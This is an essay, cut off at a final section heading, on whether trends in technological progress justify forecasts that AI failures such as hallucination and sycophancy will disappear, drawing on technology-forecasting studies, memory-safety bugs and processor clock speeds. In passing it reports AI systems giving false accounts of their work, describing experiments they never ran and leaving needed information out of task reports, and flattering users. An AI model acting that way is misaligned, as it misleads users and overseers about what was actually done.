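# Do trends in technological progress justify forecasts that particular AI failures will disappear?

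## The argument from progress and what it has to show

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one likely word after another, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Many of the models' mistakes fall into failure modes, which are recognisable kinds of error with their own cause or pattern. One example is citing an academic paper that does not exist. This is a form of hallucination, in which a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. Another failure mode is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user regardless of merit. A failure mode's failure rate is the share of uses, or of test items, in which it occurs.

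Many people expect particular AI failures to disappear because AI keeps improving. This inference is the argument from progress, and people base practical decisions on it. For example, a law firm that expects invented citations to vanish by next year has little reason to pay someone to check for them now.

O'Brien (2023), *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will ...*, an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, quotes a typical version of the argument from Shane Orlick, president of the marketing-text company Jasper AI. Orlick granted that hallucination would be hard to fix, but he was counting on companies like Google, whose search engine needs accurate content, to put resources into it. He thought it would probably "continue to get better and better over time", though he didn't know whether it would ever be perfect. He was predicting improvement,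 whereas people usually want the argument to show that a failure will disappear.

"Disappear" is ambiguous too. In its weakest sense, the original test no longer triggers the failure: researchers put the old prompts to a new model and the old mistake does not come back. A close relative may still turn up. New models almost never cite nonexistent papers, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Yet when Carnegie Mellon researchers set nine leading systems to work on 15 open scientific problems, about 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check, as Inc. Russia reported, and most often the model had described work that it never did. (GPT-6 Astra, itself one of the nine systems, did the checking and so marked its own papers along with the rest. Human scientists agreed with its marks for scientific quality only about two-thirds of the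 time, so the count deserves some caution.)

When engineers say a failure has disappeared, they usually mean that its rate in use has fallen below a stated tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which allows for disasters provided they are extremely rare. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this target as a model for AI testing.

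In the strictest sense of "disappear", the failure can no longer occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that a failure can become rare enough not to matter while still being possible. Earlier researchers had proved that, in a certain mathematical setting, every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues accept this result, but prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can have almost no probability of occurring. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a thousand pages, and hardly anyone will ever ask one.

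### The turbojet

A much better version of the argument than Orlick's starts from dangerous machines that engineers made dependable. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has often compared AI with jet engines. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he marvelled that a two-engine jetliner can fly halfway around the world on machinery that runs extremely hot, sometimes for 20 hours at a time. He said this took decades of fine-tuning, not the invention of a general principle of turbojet safety. By his account, the engine makers had no separate safety group, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He expects AI to develop the same way, with engineers adding guardrails and correcting the system when it does something unexpected.

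In premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies that sell AI systems lose business when the systems fail.
2. They release new versions often, and use of each version brings in reports of what went wrong.
3. In other dangerous machines, commercial pressure, repeated engineering and feedback from use brought failures down to a level that people accept.
4. AI systems are improving through the same process.
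5. Therefore this failure will disappear.

The phrase "this failure" turns up in the conclusion and in none of the premises. To close the gap, a forecaster has to add four things that usually go without mention:

- The failure is part of what is improving.
- It falls fast enough to reach the tolerance by the date that matters.
- No error floor, meaning a level below which the rate cannot fall without a change of method, stands above the tolerance.
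- Someone can detect the failure and has reason to fix it.

Jet engines do well on all of these criteria. The parts that produce thrust also have to survive the flight, manufacturers had decades to improve them, and when an engine fails in the air, the pilot and airline notice and the manufacturer may face legal claims. Outside pressure helped as well. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a report of a conference session, says that LeCun attributed airplane safety to careful engineering and regulation, an explanation that includes more than market forces.

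LeCun doesn't extend the turbojet comparison to today's chatbots, so anyone who cites it to show that ChatGPT's hallucinations will vanish is going further than he does. In the podcast interview, he agreed with critics that language models "are not controllable" and placed his hopes in a different design, which would choose its outputs by optimising an explicit objective that includes guardrails. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that developers can fine-tune a language model for common questions but that a long tail of other questions always remains, where "you get nonsense".

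### Does the particular failure meet the conditions?

AI does not improve evenly. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for humans. Some failures change little with new releases. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that models judging venture pitches gave a premium to an elite education in all sixteen model-runs, across five providers and thirteen months. The bias was not constant, though, and an audit result from September 2025 went out of date.

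A strength can even lead to a failure. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) examined models' replies to the person who gave them a task, and counted a reply as a failure if it left out information the person needed, didn't answer the request or was in the wrong language. Among eight current models, the failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Failures were concentrated in the replies that reported the most work, and the two models with the highest failure rates also took the most steps before replying. Eight models are too few to establish the cause, but a plausible explanation is that a system that does more also has more to leave out.

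One name may also cover several failures. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates "true sycophancy" from "uninformed deference", where the model has no firm knowledge to defend. More knowledge should reduce the deference, but it gives no similar reason to expect a model that knows the right answer to stop abandoning it under pressure. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that half of the failures in its sample fitted more than one category, and that changing the order in which the classifier tried the categories moved the share of one supposedly dominant failure across a fifty-point range. A trend in a failure rate therefore means little unless the failure is defined the same way throughout.

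How fast the rate has to fall is arithmetic. If it starts at r₀ and halves every h months, it reaches a tolerance τ after h × log₂(r₀/τ) months. Going from 8% to 0.1% takes a little over six halvings, which is more than six years at one halving a year. Now suppose there is a floor c, and only the part of the rate above c halves:

r(t) = c + (r₀ − c) × 2^(−t/h)

If the floor c is 0.5%, the rate never falls to 0.1%. Early measurements would hardly show this. After two years of yearly halving, the rate would be about 2.4% with the floor and 2.0% without it, a difference that a small test could easily miss.

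Whether the error rate has a floor depends on the failure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows consistent patterns, with arbitrary facts such as a pet's birthday. Larger models and more training data eliminate spelling mistakes but not errors about rare, patternless facts. The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), derives a lower bound for models that have completed only the first stage of training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A different method, such as training the model to say "I don't know", can get below that floor.

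Fixing a failure takes a developer with a reason to fix it, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests give developers the wrong incentive. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise similar model that admits when it doesn't know. Customers also differ in whether they want a failure fixed. Orlick told O'Brien that for Jasper's marketing clients hallucinations were "actually an added bonus", because they suggested angles the clients hadn't thought of. And a user who enjoys flattery is unlikely to report it as a fault, which makes user feedback an unreliable way to correct sycophancy.

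### Three claims that travel together

The claims that average performance is rising, that a particular failure is becoming less common, and that this failure will disappear are separate. Benchmark scores mostly support only the first. Most benchmarks measure capability, which is what a system can do at its typical or best performance. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs, including how it behaves when it fails.

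A hypothetical system that processes insurance claims handled 80% of them correctly last year and handles 95% correctly this year. In both years, it pays a large sum to the wrong person on 1% of claims. For every 1,000 claims, errors fall from 200 to 50, but ten of them are wrong payments in either year. If a wrong payment costs $5,000 and any other error costs $10 to put right, the total cost falls from $51,900 to $50,400, a drop of about 3%, even though the number of errors falls by three quarters. If the company sends the system three times as many claims because of its better score, the system will make 30 wrong payments for every ten it made before.

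A system's average accuracy limits how often any particular error can occur, provided that the test counts it as an error and includes the situations that cause it. A system that gets 99.5% of claims right can't be making wrong payments on 1% of them. The score has to be high enough to limit a rare error, though, and a system that was making wrong payments on 1% of claims could reach 95% accuracy without any change in that rate.

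Real cases are similar, though less tidy. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University asked ChatGPT whether published research supported each of 719 hypotheses, first in mid-2024 and again a year later with a newer model. *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%, but the share of false statements correctly identified rose only from 13.6% to 16.4%. A particular failure can also become less common when accuracy does not improve. On a test of short factual questions described by OpenAI, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. The newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer 52% of the time, compared with 1% for the older model.

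Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. They asked whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, can judge fairly well when it is right, and avoids severe damage when it fails. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, but some parts of it improved more. Models' stated confidence came to match their accuracy better, and recent models broke rules much less often. Consistency hardly changed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, but because progress on them was uneven, anyone forecasting whether a particular failure will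 disappear needs to know which of these trends it follows.

### "It will never go away"

The opposite argument is about as common: hallucination is inherent to the technology, so it will always occur. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien "This isn't fixable", on the grounds that language models only assemble likely strings of words and are right only by chance. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* calls hallucinations inevitable but allows that they may become less frequent.

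The argument that a failure is permanent because of how the technology works has the same kind of gap. Such a failure is permanent only if later versions keep its cause and nobody finds a way around it. For hallucination, that might be a search tool, a separate checker or a model that abstains. The library guide lists the paper by Kalai and his co-authors among its references, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* likewise presents permanent hallucination as the company's own view. But OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

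This disagreement is partly about wording. Orlick doubts that AI will ever be perfect, and the librarians expect the error rate to drop, so both could be right. Bender makes the more interesting claim that the remaining errors will probably be obscure ones, which readers find harder to notice. That premise is about a particular failure, and somebody could test it.

Pessimists also tend to treat old measurements as current. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a 68% score for GPT-4o in September 2024, which remains valid as an observation from that date. But "Large language models achieve 68%" is a claim about a population of systems that has since changed. Forecasting that a failure will persist because a 2024 model had it is no better justified than forecasting that it will disappear because the 2026 models are more capable.

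### Where to start counting

A forecaster who knows little about a failure's cause can still use the share of similar past failures that were fixed as the starting probability that this one will be fixed too. The set of similar failures is called a reference class. Hallucination belongs to many reference classes, which can give different starting probabilities.

If hallucination is classed with the failures of all technologies, such as engine failures and bursting boilers, a cure looks likely. But the cases that come to mind are mostly survivors, since people stop using machines that never become dependable, and many of the cures took decades. If it is classed with software failures, the forecast depends on whether it is compared to one bug or to all the bugs in a program. A programmer who can reproduce a reported bug can often find and change the faulty lines, so that bug will probably be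 fixed, but a large program is very unlikely ever to be free of bugs. It isn't obvious which of these hallucination resembles, since it has no faulty line to change and comes from billions of numerical settings that the model acquired in training.

"Documented AI failures" is a closer comparison. UA.News reports that researchers retested 50 widely cited behaviours on newer models and nearly half had mostly disappeared, which would put the starting probability near even. That figure holds for the weakest sense of "disappear", where the old prompts stop working, and for failures famous enough that developers had probably heard of them. A forecaster who cares about whether a failure rate stays within a tolerance in everyday use, or about a failure nobody has publicised, should start with a lower probability.

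Even this class mixes spelling mistakes with wrong birthdays. A narrower class, such as errors about facts that appear once in the training text, would match the cause better but leave very few past cases to count. No formula determines how narrow the class should be. The starting probability should be revised using evidence about the failure itself: whether it has been falling, how far it can fall, and who would notice if it stopped falling.

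## What statistical studies of technology trends can predict

Technology in general is only loosely comparable to any one AI failure, but it is the reference class with the best records. Researchers have at least a decade of yearly cost figures for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and have tested how well extrapolating from those figures would have predicted later costs.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

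Gordon Moore, later the chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general pattern in which a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. A μ of −0.10 means the cost drops by about 9.5% a year.

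Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, relates cost to experience instead of time. Each time cumulative production doubles, the cost falls by a fixed share. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated that share at about 23% for solar panels.

People who expect an AI failure to disappear because millions of people use the systems and report what goes wrong are relying on something like Wright's law, while those who just expect next year's model to be better are closer to Moore's. The two laws differ little in how well they forecast. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies and found Wright's law the most accurate, with Moore's not far behind. One formula that combined the two laws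 fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws across 51 products and gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which real forecasters don't have. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

The reason is that cumulative production is a running total, so one good or bad year hardly changes it, and in most of these industries the total grew at a fairly steady exponential rate. If that total doubles on a regular schedule, a cost that falls with every doubling falls on a regular schedule too. For solar panels, the two laws gave almost identical forecasts.

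It is hard to tell from the data whether production experience causes technologies to improve. Lafond and colleagues caution that researchers have established a correlation between cost and cumulative production, but not that one causes the other. Wright's law is therefore weak support for the idea that heavy use will eliminate a failure. Forecast errors in Nagy and colleagues' data also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to forecast them.

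### How wide the error bars are

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such a trend. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost changes by the usual amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. The volatility K is the typical size of the shocks. Nothing pulls the cost back to its old trend line after a shock, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year.

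Researchers tested a forecasting model on 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date and comparing them with what happened. For each starting date, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over six years and extended it up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The trends were consistent enough to be useful, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model implied. Beyond roughly 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though too few of the data series are long enough to be certain.

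In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error in the forecast log cost is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecast is for τ years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes the forecaster has observed. The first term, τ, accounts for the new shock that each future year adds. The second term accounts for any error in the estimated drift, which repeats each year.

Suppose a technology's cost has a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, roughly the values for solar panels, and a forecaster uses ten years of data to predict the cost five years ahead. The central forecast is e^(−0.5), or 0.61 times today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (5 + 25/10), or about 0.169, so the standard deviation is 0.41. Two standard deviations either way give a range from 0.27 to 1.38 times today's cost, and there is about an 11% chance that the cost won't fall at all.

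Even this range is too narrow, because shocks in the real data tended to carry over from one year to the next. The simple formula leaves out this autocorrelation, and it understated the squared errors by a factor of about two in Farmer and Lafond's tests. Their correction widens the range in the example to 0.21 to 1.77 and raises the chance of no improvement to about 17%.

Over longer periods, the direction of change becomes easier to predict but its size becomes harder. The simple formula puts the chance of no improvement in the example at 26% after one year and 4% after twenty. But by the twentieth year, the top of the forecast range is about a hundred times the bottom. A forecast that the failure rate will probably fall isn't enough for a law firm that wants to stop checking citations, because the firm needs to know that the rate will be below some tolerance by a particular date.

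Solar panels show how well the method can work under good conditions. Their price per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of price changes to work with. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### The technologies that leave a record

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. The dropped technologies included crude oil, gasoline, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This was reasonable because they wanted to know how steadily improving technologies go on improving. But someone who asks whether a particular AI failure will disappear doesn't yet know whether it resembles the 53 technologies they kept or the 13 they dropped. Farmer and Lafond also used the complete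 record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at one of their earlier starting dates couldn't have done.

Selection also happened before anyone ran a test. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data for a product whose basic unit had stayed the same, which excludes a product abandoned after four years. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published experience curves, and they warn that the sample is probably strongly biased. Analysts presumably have more reason to publish a curve when it slopes downward.

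Even within this favourable sample, the pace varies widely. At the observed rates, the cost of DNA sequencing halves in about ten months, while the cost in the American milk series takes about 35 years to halve. The technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, so a forecast that an AI failure will decline at the pace of computer hardware should have error bars as wide as hardware's.

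### What unit cost leaves out

Nearly all of these series measure the cost of one unit, such as a watt of solar capacity or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture a technology's performance, and they chose unit cost because it allows comparisons between very different products. Other measures of the same product can show a different trend. Processor clock speeds, for instance, levelled off while transistor counts kept rising.

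Cost trends give some information about faults that the manufacturer pays for. A factory that scraps defective panels has to recover their cost from the good ones, so there is a limit to how many it can scrap and still charge a very low price. Faults that the manufacturer doesn't pay for don't affect the price in the same way. A language model uses about as much computing power to write an invented citation as a real one, so the price of its output can keep falling while the share of invented citations stays the same.

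Removing a fault can even make a technology's cost trend look worse. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, and that this has affected the price of coal and nuclear power. Someone who looked only at costs would mistake these improvements for a decline in the technology.

### Forecasts with a date

"Hallucinations will be gone by 2028" predicts an event, so the record of past forecasts of events is in one way a closer comparison than cost curves. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) graded a large set of such forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to the summary in Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, about 38% of forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those that looked further. To succeed, a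 forecast had to get the timing right to within 30% of its horizon, so a technology predicted in 2000 to arrive in 2010 had to arrive between 2007 and 2013.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts that got the date wrong were as likely to be too late as too early. Experts had the best record on whether something would eventually happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. An expert's confidence that an AI failure will eventually be fixed may therefore deserve more weight than the year the expert predicts.

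However, neither 38% nor 14% is a sound starting probability for AI failures. Muehlhauser reviewed this literature for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there is usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so a 38% success rate might be impressive or poor depending on how hard the questions were. Fye and colleagues did compare the forecasts they studied with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser didn't find it convincing.

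Some of the record is encouraging for forecasts about computing. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. But Kott and Perconti, summarising the same exercise, put the figure for computers and communications at about 80%. In their own assessment of 81 military forecasts, they also found that those about information technology did much better than those about physical weapons and equipment.

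Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* checked forecasts for six energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Extrapolating trends was more accurate than asking experts, but every method underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies, probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. This evidence doesn't support a general rule that progress falls short of forecasts.

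Kott and Perconti's findings are hard to apply to AI failures because it is much easier to show that a technology has arrived than that a fault has disappeared. They counted a military technology as having arrived if one working system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use in any technologically developed country. In the sense that matters to most users, a failure has disappeared only when it is rare wherever people use the system. One laboratory model that never invents a citation would meet Kott and Perconti's standard but fall far short of what those users need.

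### AI's own trend

The trend in AI itself is better evidence for the argument from progress than the trend in solar panels. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) report that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the growth rate nearly doubled after April 2024, to about 15 points a year, and the score has kept rising at about that pace since.

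AI systems have improved very quickly on some tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The best score rose from 3% in May 2025 to about 95% in September 2026, so anyone who said in 2025 that AI would never manage such puzzles was wrong. If "failure" means being unable to do a task, this is strong evidence that failures can nearly disappear within 16 months.

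But both measures count tasks solved. The overall score can rise while a particular failure stays as common as before, as with the insurance system's average accuracy. Nobody can convert 15 index points into a specific drop in invented citations. The same problem applies to time horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate) and to scaling laws that relate a model's size to its average error in predicting text.

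The capability trend is relevant to failures caused by a lack of ability, such as mistakes in arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence about sycophancy in a model that can already give the right answer.

### A record of the failure itself

To apply Farmer and Lafond's method to an AI failure, a forecaster would have to replace the cost series with a series of failure rates. Suppose that 8% of a system's citations today are invented, and that eleven yearly measurements show the same drift and volatility as in the earlier example. The central forecast for five years from now would be 4.9%, with a range from about 2.1% to 11%. At that pace, the central forecast would take 44 years to reach 0.1%. The rate for a real AI failure might fall much faster, but a forecaster would have to measure that failure to find out.

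Cicek and colleagues tested ChatGPT on research hypotheses in 2024 and again in 2025, which gives only one yearly change. That is enough for a rough estimate of drift but not of volatility, so nobody can put error bars on the extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected error, when the forecaster has to estimate volatility from the same data, needs at least four changes and therefore five measurements. New AI models come out more than once a year, so researchers wouldn't have to wait a year between measurements. But Farmer and Lafond tested yearly cost data, and somebody would have to repeat the hindcasting on AI failure rates to learn whether the method works there too. That test should include tracked failures that didn't improve, or it will have the same selection problem as the cost data.

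Each measurement needs enough questions as well as a consistent definition. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test with 1,000 questions will produce about ten failures, and chance will typically move that count by about three in either direction. That 30% variation is twice the yearly volatility in the solar example and could easily be mistaken for progress or decline. As failures become rarer, the test needs more questions to stay equally precise.

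Even a long and careful series of measurements can't show that a failure has become impossible, because a failure rate that falls exponentially approaches zero without reaching it. To show that it's impossible, someone would have to explain what causes the failure and why that cause is gone.

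## Technical problems that persisted, stalled or were solved

Failure rates can show that a problem is shrinking without showing why. The reasons are easier to find in older technologies, where engineers have had time to work out what happened. Memory-safety bugs in software persisted for more than a decade despite every remedy, then fell quickly in one large system. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stopped rising. Airliners now seldom fly into mountains but still run off runways. Most experimental drugs still fail in human trials. Progress in speech recognition stalled for years until a new method restarted it. In most of these cases, extrapolating the trend would at some point have produced a badly wrong forecast.

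### Memory-safety bugs

Programmers who write in C or C++ manage memory manually. If a program sets aside room for 100 characters and then writes 120, the last 20 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The program may also keep using a piece of memory after releasing it for other uses. An attacker who triggers such a bug can sometimes take control of the program.

Microsoft (2019) reported that these bugs made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which it assigned a CVE each year. (A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws.) According to Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019), the share had hardly changed in over a decade. The bugs persisted despite programmer training, code review, software that analysed code for mistakes, and fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of malformed input to see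 what makes it crash.

The bugs could have become rarer while their share held steady, if every kind of bug was declining together. But Microsoft's security team thought the problem was getting worse as the company's code base grew.

One bug in the Edge browser shows why fixing individual bugs did so little. The program correctly checked a position in a string of text, ran a line that could change the string's length, and then used the old position. Moving the check closer to the point of use fixed the bug, but Microsoft's engineers warned that a simple reorganisation of the code could bring it back. C++ also didn't prevent other programmers from making the same mistake elsewhere.

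Google (2024) explained the long plateau by looking at how long bugs survive. If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average before someone finds and fixes it, the share that remains after t years is:

e^(−t/λ)

If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, about 13.5% of the original ones remain after five years, so new code has about 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. Lifetimes from a large study of open-source software give a smaller ratio, about 3.4, but under both estimates most vulnerabilities are in recent code.

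Suppose programmers add 100 of these bugs a year and each survives for 2.5 years on average. The number in the code settles at 250. If better tools halve the average lifetime, the number falls to 125, but if the company then writes new code twice as fast, it climbs back to 250. As long as the company keeps writing code faster, bug-finding tools have to keep improving to hold the total steady. If programmers stop adding bugs and the average lifetime stays at 2.5 years, the number remaining halves about every 21 months.

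Google's Android team came close to doing that. Around 2019, it began writing more new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent most of these mistakes automatically, and left most of the old code alone. Google (2022) reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. The number rose slightly in 2023, but by September 2024 Google was estimating 36 for that year. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% of Android's total in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the share below 20% for 2025.

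A forecaster who expected in 2008 that better tools would solve the problem would have been wrong for the next ten years. The industry trend was still flat in 2018, and extrapolating it would have missed the fall that followed.

Nobody ran a controlled experiment, and Google was reporting on its own policy. Google acknowledged in 2022 that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation and that other factors may have contributed. It had also been adding defences to its C and C++ code. Its best evidence that the languages mattered is that other projects adopted the same defences without a similar shift in their kinds of vulnerabilities.

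The total number of vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins stayed at around 20 a month over those years. The published shares imply that reports of other kinds of vulnerability roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. Android still became safer because memory-safety bugs were much more dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36% of all vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones. Someone would have had to track the two groups separately to see both the fall in memory-safety bugs and the rise in other kinds.

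Memory-safety bugs can still occur in the new code. Android uses Rust in place of C and C++ for low-level work, and Rust lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe" for operations that the language can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections. In 2025, the team found a memory-safety bug in Rust code shortly before it would have reached the public. An older defence in the memory system would have kept attackers from exploiting the bug.

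Vander Stoep used that one bug in roughly 5 million lines of Rust to estimate a density of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for Android's C and C++. One bug is very little to base a rate on, and people have had much longer to search the older code. But if the Rust code had fifty undiscovered bugs, its density would still be about a hundredth of the figure for C and C++.

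Memory-safe languages were available long before 2019, and Microsoft's teams already used one, C#, for many new features. But these languages usually need extra software running in the background to manage memory, which operating systems and other low-level software often can't accommodate. Rust offered most of the protection without needing it. Replacing old code still takes time. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) reports that the modem software in Google's phones still contained tens of megabytes of C and C++ code when the company added a Rust component to it in April 2026.

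### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock sets the pace of its work. At 1 gigahertz (GHz), it ticks a billion times a second. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, compiles 40 years of data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Clock frequency rose 200-fold between Intel's mid-1980s 80386 and its Pentium 4, but the paper reports that it has stagnated since 2000. *Dennard scaling*, a blog post by jpluimers (2025) that quotes Wikipedia, says the plateau began in 2005, at about 4 GHz. The dates probably differ because the climb slowed before it stopped. Some desktop chips now run slightly faster than 4 GHz.

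Transistor counts kept rising, growing 16,000-fold in the 25 years after the 80386, or doubling roughly every 22 months. Forecasts based on Moore's law in its original form, which was about transistors, were therefore right, but it was wrong to assume that clock speed would keep rising too.

The cause was heat. The power that a chip's switching circuits use is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is their capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to switch them), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. In 1974, the engineer Robert Dennard described how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of s, then s² times as many transistors fit into the same area, each with 1/s of the capacitance. If designers also divide the voltage by s and multiply the frequency by s, the power used per unit of area changes by:

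s² × (1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1

In other words, it stays the same. But the industry didn't keep to this recipe. Horowitz (2014), who also worked on the processor database, notes that in the 1990s designers lowered voltage more slowly than the transistors shrank and raised frequency faster. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, the features on a chip became 16 times smaller, voltage fell fourfold and frequency rose 200-fold. The same calculation gives:

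16² × (1/16) × (1/4²) × 200 = 200

Power-saving designs held the actual increase in power density to a little over 32-fold by 2005, but then the savings stopped growing. Chip designers gave up on faster clocks and looked for ways to do more work in each clock cycle.

The semiconductor industry's own projections missed most of the slowdown in clock speeds. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set out what chipmakers and their suppliers would need in the coming years, and its 2001 edition had more than 800 contributors. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reports that the 1999 edition projected clock speeds of 3.5 GHz in 2004 and 4.15 GHz in 2005. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, presented the 2001 edition's projections of 4.0 GHz in 2004, 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5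 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The projection for 2004 was close, but the one for 2016 was about seven times too high.

The roadmap's contributors expected growth in clock speed to slow. Clock speed had been doubling every two years, and they projected a doubling every three years until 2010 and about every five years after that. Kahng explained in his slides that about half of the past gains had come from giving the processor less to do in each clock cycle, and that designers were approaching a practical limit on this method. He also warned that they were running out of room to gain speed by using more power.

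The roadmap's figures were partly targets, and the slides use the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knows how to meet. The roadmap's 2007 edition cut its figure for long-run growth in clock speed to about 8% a year, citing limits on how much power a chip could affordably use.

Projections like these can also be mistaken for data. The notes to a chart called *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* list historical figures for 1976 to 1999 and the roadmap's projections for 2001 to 2016. A reader who took the whole line for historical data would have seen forty years of exponential growth, but more than a third of those years were covered only by projections, which turned out to be wrong.

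Past clock speeds gave little indication of a ceiling. Farmer and Lafond's random walk would have projected continued growth, with error bars based on past fluctuations. The problem was visible in power density, which had been rising for years. Someone forecasting an AI failure may likewise need to measure both the failure rate and whatever the improvement is using up, such as good training data or the computing time that users will pay for.

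Whether this case counts as a failure depends on what people wanted. ACCU, a programmers' association, reports that scores on a standard processor benchmark kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising. If the problem was that computers were too slow, engineers went on solving it by other means. But a programmer who was counting on a 10 GHz chip to speed up software that could only do one thing at a time had to rewrite the software or wait.

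### Airliners, drugs and speech

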